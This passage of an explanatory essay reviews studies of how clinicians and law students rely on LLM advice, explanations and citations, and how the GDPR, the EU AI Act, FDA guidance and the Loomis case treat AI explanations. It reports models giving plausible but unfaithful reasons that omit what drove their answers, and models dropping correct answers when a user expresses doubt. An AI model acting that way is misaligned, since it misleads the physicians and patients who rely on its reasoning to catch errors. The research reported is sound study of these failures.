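Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the diagnosis alone (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses equally often with and without the reasoning, as the last column shows, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors. When the diagnosis was correct but the reasoning was flawed, radiologists still matched the diagnosis 94.0% of the time.

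Some of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis out of 20 right with step-by-step reasoning, which could account for up to five percentage points. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But that advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which advice made the most difference.

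The list of five diagnoses was the only format that clearly increased over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes readers less likely to think of diagnoses missing from it.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, measured the effects of a model's diagnoses and its reasoning separately by showing physicians first one and then the other. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They first worked alone, then saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally saw its reasoning. Their scores improved significantly after they saw the list, mainly among those who were not blood specialists, but the reasoning brought no significant further gain. The reasoning may have added little because the list had already given physicians most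 of what they could use.

When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians seldom improved, with or without the reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe these outputs as misleading. However, their analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and a list without the correct diagnosis would be unlikely to improve anyone's answer. The result is therefore clearer evidence of a lack of benefit than of harm.

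Two other experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to agree with a conclusion. Umerenkov and colleagues, as summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested predictions from census and student records. Participants followed the predictions more often with a neutrally worded explanation than with none, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The most persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them overdone.

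### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points.

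The trial paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but the comparison group had good advice on all six cases. Physicians in the other group who ignored every planted error would still have had three fewer correct recommendations to help them. A group without AI would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled. The trial also had no group that received the advice without its supporting arguments, so the effect of those arguments cannot be separated from the effect of the advice.

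Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

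Warning readers how accurate advice is likely to be may help them more than giving reasons for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings did not explain how ChatGPT reached its recommendations. The benefit would probably be smaller if the advice contained fewer errors.

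### Citations that seem to support the answer

Medical chatbots increasingly cite sources, which physicians can check in addition to the model's own reasons. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and could revise their own answer.

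Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers in 736 decisions. The table shows what happened when only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
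| Physician | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded. But they did not vary the citations experimentally, and physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Some wrong answers may have been more convincing than others, leading physicians both to accept the answer and to rate its citation more favorably. No group saw answers without citations, so the size of the citations' effect is unknown. Physicians also had a second chance to think about every question, because they answered before and after seeing CORA's answer.

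The switching was defensible as a policy. When a citation seemed supportive and only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. By the paper's counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. When a model is more accurate than its users, deferring to it raises their average accuracy. An explanation that merely encourages agreement will therefore look helpful, even though it leaves patients worse off when it leads their physician to abandon a right answer.

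CORA's citations are also weak evidence of how it reached its answers. Searching for passages raised the underlying model's accuracy on this type of question by only 1.4 points, so the model would probably have given many of the same answers without the passages.

### Law students and debt cases

Controlled experiments on legal decisions are few, and most of them use students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real court's work. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule one out.

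They built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to assess each requirement. It extracts quotations from the case file, checks that they occur there, and uses the verified quotations to write a recommendation and an explanation. For example, it may recommend accepting that the complaint gives the date of the last payment, and quote the sentence containing the date with its page number.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of the students with the assistant. Those with it averaged about 94% accuracy on the seven requirements, compared with about 88% for those without it, and reviewed cases 25.9% faster. They were also about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, though this difference was not shown to be significant. In the medical studies by Chanda et al. and Spitzer et al., the model alone was at least as accurate as the physicians it advised.

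Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Of the 11 cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment, students rejected 9 with the assistant and 8 without it. The gain was much larger for judgments that claimed too much money, where students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it. Students caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided.

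Worledge and colleagues included quotations because earlier research had found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they let users verify a recommendation. Their experiment doesn't test this, since no group saw recommendations without quotations. However, the largest gains came on requirements where a fact is slow to find but quick to check. Users can make that check whether or not the model based its recommendation on the quotation. A quotation can show that the complaint states a date, but not that the rest of the file is consistent with it.

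Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlights or AI summaries. Highlights cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. No comparable experiment appears to have given practicing lawyers or judges a predicted ruling with an explanation. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that courts have responded to more than 1,500 cases involving invented AI content by telling lawyers to check their filings carefully. It argues that lawyers need evidence of how often these tools fail, and how easy the failures are to detect, to know how far to rely on them.

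### When the reader objects

Physicians can question a language model's explanation. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026) tested how models respond to such doubt. Using MIMIC-III records, the researchers asked language models to explain predictions of death in hospital and to say whether they agreed with the predictions, then expressed doubt. Models trained to follow instructions frequently reversed their position. Models trained to reason before answering were more consistent, but they also reversed their position in some cases.

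The idea of doubt robustness comes from *Medal Matters* (2024), which found that models became less accurate on questions about Olympic rankings after a user expressed doubt without offering evidence. In a medical example from *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), a model correctly attributed a patient's breathing failure to fat embolism and chose the matching tissue finding. When asked whether it was sure, it changed its answer to a large blood clot in the lung.

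A user's doubt about a risk estimate cannot change what produced the estimate. If a model responds to the doubt by explaining the estimate differently, at least one of the two explanations is wrong or incomplete. It is less serious if the model only changes its answer on whether the estimate is correct, because it may do so without changing its explanation of where the estimate came from.

The pilot also reports that the models relied heavily on the predictions they were given instead of the patients' actual outcomes, and that this made the explanations less faithful. But an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful to the model that made the prediction. The practical danger is that a language model will give reasons for any predicted risk it is shown, even a wrong one.

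The reversals matter because questioning is a natural way to test advice. If a model reverses right answers as readily as wrong ones, a physician learns nothing from challenging it. The pilot tested only models, so how physicians react to such reversals is unknown.

### A defence of approximate explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations are worth having even though they only approximate the model. The paper responds to critics such as Rudin, who argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and to others who think it gives only a false sense of understanding.

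One argument for explanations is that they can make clinicians more accurate. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on x-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with highlights than with the model's output alone. They followed correct predictions more often and overruled wrong ones more often. But in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, highlights did not significantly protect clinicians from wrong outputs, and in Spitzer and colleagues' study, seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to repeat its errors.

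The difference may come from the task. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot for a lesion, much as a law student can read a quoted date. It is harder to tell from a highlight on an x-ray whether pneumonia or heart failure caused a patient's breathing to fail.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that an inaccurate explanation can give users a working understanding of a model, as idealized models do in science. They cite a study in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports this for the reasons models state for their own answers, but its scores are averages, which don't show whether an explanation will help a physician treating a particular patient.

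A third argument is that clinicians have to defend their decisions, and an explanation can give them evidence for doing so, especially alongside information about how the system was built and how reliable it is. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a good justification need not be the real reason. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money, which is a good justification, but the real motive is fear for the manager's own position. They concede in a footnote that such a justification is a poor guide to action, because the manager would still refuse if money became available. Similarly, a test result that a model cites but did not use may justify the diagnosis, but a physician who orders a new test and gets a different result can't expect the model's answer to change.

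The critics' most serious objection is that a convincing but unfaithful explanation hides errors. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations are also often biased and encourage overconfidence, yet medicine relies on them. They add that developers can reduce the risk, for instance by making clinicians reach their own judgment before they see the model's. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians recorded their own answers first, but in cases where CORA was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so we can't tell whether recording answers first helped.

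The user studies provide only indirect evidence that unfaithful explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians rarely resisted a wrong answer when the citations supporting it looked convincing, but they did not measure whether the citations reflected how the model reached the answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians' accuracy fell even though the explanations revealed the model's error, so unfaithfulness did not cause the decline. A direct test would involve showing two groups the same wrong outputs with equally convincing explanations, faithful for one group and unfaithful for the other, and comparing how often each group accepted the outputs.

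## What the law requires an explanation to show

Some people have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not it improves decisions. Lawmakers do not use the words "faithful" and "plausible", but the difference between them affects what their rules achieve. If a rule requires only good reasons, a hospital can comply by giving a justification that its model never used.

### A refused phone contract

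The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

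The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this information did not let her understand how the firm had reached the score.

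The firm disclosed nothing further, so CK asked a second court to enforce the ruling. More seriously, the explanation she had already received was easy to read but apparently wrong. The second court noticed that her score showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the Austrian court confirms that the two results differed, the firm must also explain why.

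An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the firm disclose CK's data, its mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The information is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do if the explanation is unintelligible or vague. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the firm used, and the firm must provide one even when the processing is complex.

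For a language model, the equivalent of the formula would be billions of weights, from which CK would learn nothing. With an additive model such as CALM, she could get a short, accurate list of how much each section of a document contributed to the output, but she would not learn which facts within a section counted against her.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to ablation. A statement such as "with a longer employment record, you would have received the contract" can be true of a model without describing its internal computation, and the firm can check it by running the model again. But such statements have the same weaknesses as the removal tests on exam questions. To make them reliably, a firm that uses a language model would need to run it repeatedly and compare the effect of the change with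 the effect of harmless edits.

CK would still have trouble checking what the firm told her. The expert had also proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own. If the list were detailed enough, she could have tested whether the explanation predicted other people's results, much as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether a model's reasons helped to predict its next answer. The Court did not give her a general right to such a list. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but the person who receives it may depend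 on an official to check whether it is faithful.

The right covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not normally apply when a physician weighs a risk estimate against other evidence. However, in the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The right could therefore apply to Dun & Bradstreet, even though it had only supplied a score and the phone operator had refused the contract. A hospital that followed a model's scores almost automatically might also come under the rule. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

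### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the right to decisions that people make with the help of certain AI systems. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text as *Article 86*. A person may request an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The request goes to the deployer, the organization that uses the system, not to the developer. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR remains the main source for fully automated decisions.

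Article 86 covers nearly all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the administration of justice and access to essential services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. The entry on justice covers systems that judges, or others on their behalf, use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. A model that advised a judge on whether to find a violation would normally fall under this entry, but the same model would not if a law firm used it to forecast a ruling for a client.

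Annex III covers a narrow set of health uses, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. A system with a listed use can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

Article 86 refers only to Annex III, but many medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI device covered by these laws is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale. A patient whose physician used a certified device of this kind to predict the risk of death may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The right would apply if the device also had a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage.

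It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because the right to an explanation of high-risk systems took effect before the rules that define those systems. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

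Another amended provision, Article 111(2), suggests that the later date applies. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, it applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this leaves practically every Annex III system in use in December 2026 outside Article 86 for now. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

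It is also less clear that Article 86 requires faithfulness, because it concerns the decision and not the model's computation. A judge could explain that a system had found the relevant precedents, then give her own reasons for the ruling. That might be a complete answer, even though it would not explain why the system chose those precedents. If an official just follows a recommendation, how the model produced it matters more, and a plausible but invented explanation would misdescribe how the decision was made. The European consumer organization BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice relied on the same purpose to interpret the GDPR and may do so again, but it does not appear to have ruled on Article 86 yet.

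The deployer may also be unable to examine the model. A court or health service that uses a closed commercial model has only removal tests, the model's stated reasons and whatever help the developer offers.

### Independent review in the United States

The American rule on clinical software exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. It does not give anyone a right to an explanation. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation, which is not legally binding, in the latest version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026).

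To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, which includes discharge summaries. It must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. It must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the latest version of the guidance, gives the FDA's advice on meeting the last condition. Developers should state the intended use and the patients it covers, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. They should also describe the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected information.

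The FDA expects an adequate plain-language account "regardless of the complexity of the software", even if the software is proprietary. It does not ask for code or weights. A summary of the general approach may be enough to explain how the software works, and the FDA mentions AI techniques only as an example of such an approach. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the topics the guidance does not address.

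Two of the FDA's examples show what it expects of a trained model. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, analyzes a patient's record, including the radiologist's written findings, and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the condition because the physician does not learn enough about its inputs or how the developer separated training from testing, and cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The other program, for kidney failure, meets the condition. It applies a published guideline, shows how the patient's information matches the criteria for each treatment, and indicates what is missing from the record. A language model that learned to make recommendations directly from records has no such criteria to show.

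The phrase "variables that influenced the recommendations" describes a faithful explanation. But the FDA asks developers to describe studies of how well the recommendations perform, not to test whether the variables they display are the ones that influenced the model. A plausible explanation could also serve part of the rule's purpose, because a physician can judge the recommendation against a cited guideline whether or not the model used it. That judgment may not be very independent, though. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one.

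The FDA recognizes this risk for urgent decisions. It argues that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have little time, so software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the condition. A sepsis alarm is therefore a medical device, however good its explanations are. Covington notes that the FDA has not yet clarified which decisions count as time-critical, which matters for models that predict death. The FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, provided that it otherwise meets the conditions. It does intend to regulate one that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements to guide immediate treatment. A model that predicts death in hospital from an admission note falls between these examples.

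If the software fails the condition, the FDA regulates it as a device, and the developer can still sell an opaque model to hospitals.

### A secret score at sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a much weaker form of explanation in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The case concerned COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that Rudin later criticized. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent.

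The presentence report gave Loomis high scores for all three types of reoffending risk that COMPAS measured. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The trial judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

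Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS prevented him from checking its accuracy and so violated his right to due process. An expert witness testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people were from Wisconsin. According to Midpage's summary of *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the State replied that Loomis had seen his scores and the answers they were based on, and could have challenged any errors. Seeing this information would let a defendant correct inaccurate answers, but not question how much weight COMPAS gave to the accurate ones.

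The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, within limits quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison a defendant or how long the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether the defendant can safely stay in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the score must carry written warnings. According to the eDiscovery Daily Blog, one warning is that trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the factors are weighted.

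The court thus required an explanation of the sentence but not of the score. It concluded that the score had not been decisive, because the trial judge had given other reasons. The trial judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody can test that claim by ablation, because the judge cannot forget the score and sentence Loomis again. He may have given his reasons sincerely and still left out part of the score's influence.

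*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* required an authority or court to see the disputed information when trade secrecy was claimed. The Wisconsin judges allowed the score without seeing how the developer calculated it. A European defendant could not necessarily use the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because separate EU legislation covers the use of personal data in criminal proceedings.

### Testing two explanations against the rules

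Suppose a public health service uses a language model to read referral letters and select patients for home care. One letter describes a woman with heart failure who walks without help and lives with her daughter. The model recommends refusing her. An attribution map, a copy of the letter with the highest-scoring words colored, colors "lives with her daughter" most strongly. The model's stated reasons are that she is mobile and her condition is stable.

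The table applies each rule to a different version of this invented case. In the GDPR version, the service refuses her automatically. In the Article 86 version, an official makes the decision. In the FDA version, similar software advises an American physician on treatment.

| Rule | What the attribution map supplies | What the stated reasons supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Facts that may have counted against her | A readable account that she can dispute | Evidence that the account matches the procedure applied |
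| Article 86 | Little about the official's decision | Possible main elements, if the official adopted them | The role of the model in the procedure |
| FDA rule | Candidates for the key variables | A link between her condition and a guideline, if the model cites one | Training data, study results and missing information |

The disagreement between the two explanations about the daughter matters under the GDPR. The service could delete every mention of her from the letter and run the model several times. If the refusals turned into approvals, and harmless edits did not have this effect, the stated reasons would have omitted a fact that the service's procedure actually used. They would then be inadequate under the Court's ruling, even though both are true and medically sensible. The omission could also harm the patient. If the daughter had since moved away, the patient would have a strong objection,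 but the explanation would lead her to argue about her mobility instead.

The map would not be enough either. It does not show her in plain language what would have changed the result, and its colors depend on the method, as they did for "denies chest pain". A map made by occlusion is the most useful here because each score comes from an actual change to the letter, unlike an attention weight.

An unfaithful explanation might satisfy Article 86. Suppose the official reads the model's reasons, finds them convincing and refuses the patient because she is mobile and stable. Those are then the official's own reasons, and the service could truthfully present them as the main elements of the decision. It would also have to disclose that the official had followed a model's recommendation. But the patient might never learn about her daughter's role, unless the courts read Article 86 as requiring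 an explanation of the recommendation too.

The map could be a useful warning to the American physician that the software treats family support as a reason against professional care. Neither explanation would replace the information about data and testing that the FDA recommends. If the stated reasons cited a guideline and matched the patient's condition to it, they would look much like the output of the kidney-failure program. That program applies its guideline to reach a recommendation, whereas a language model may cite a guideline for a recommendation it reached another way. Experiments with exam questions have shown that stated reasons can omit what changed a model's answer, but the FDA's advice includes no test that would reveal such an omission.
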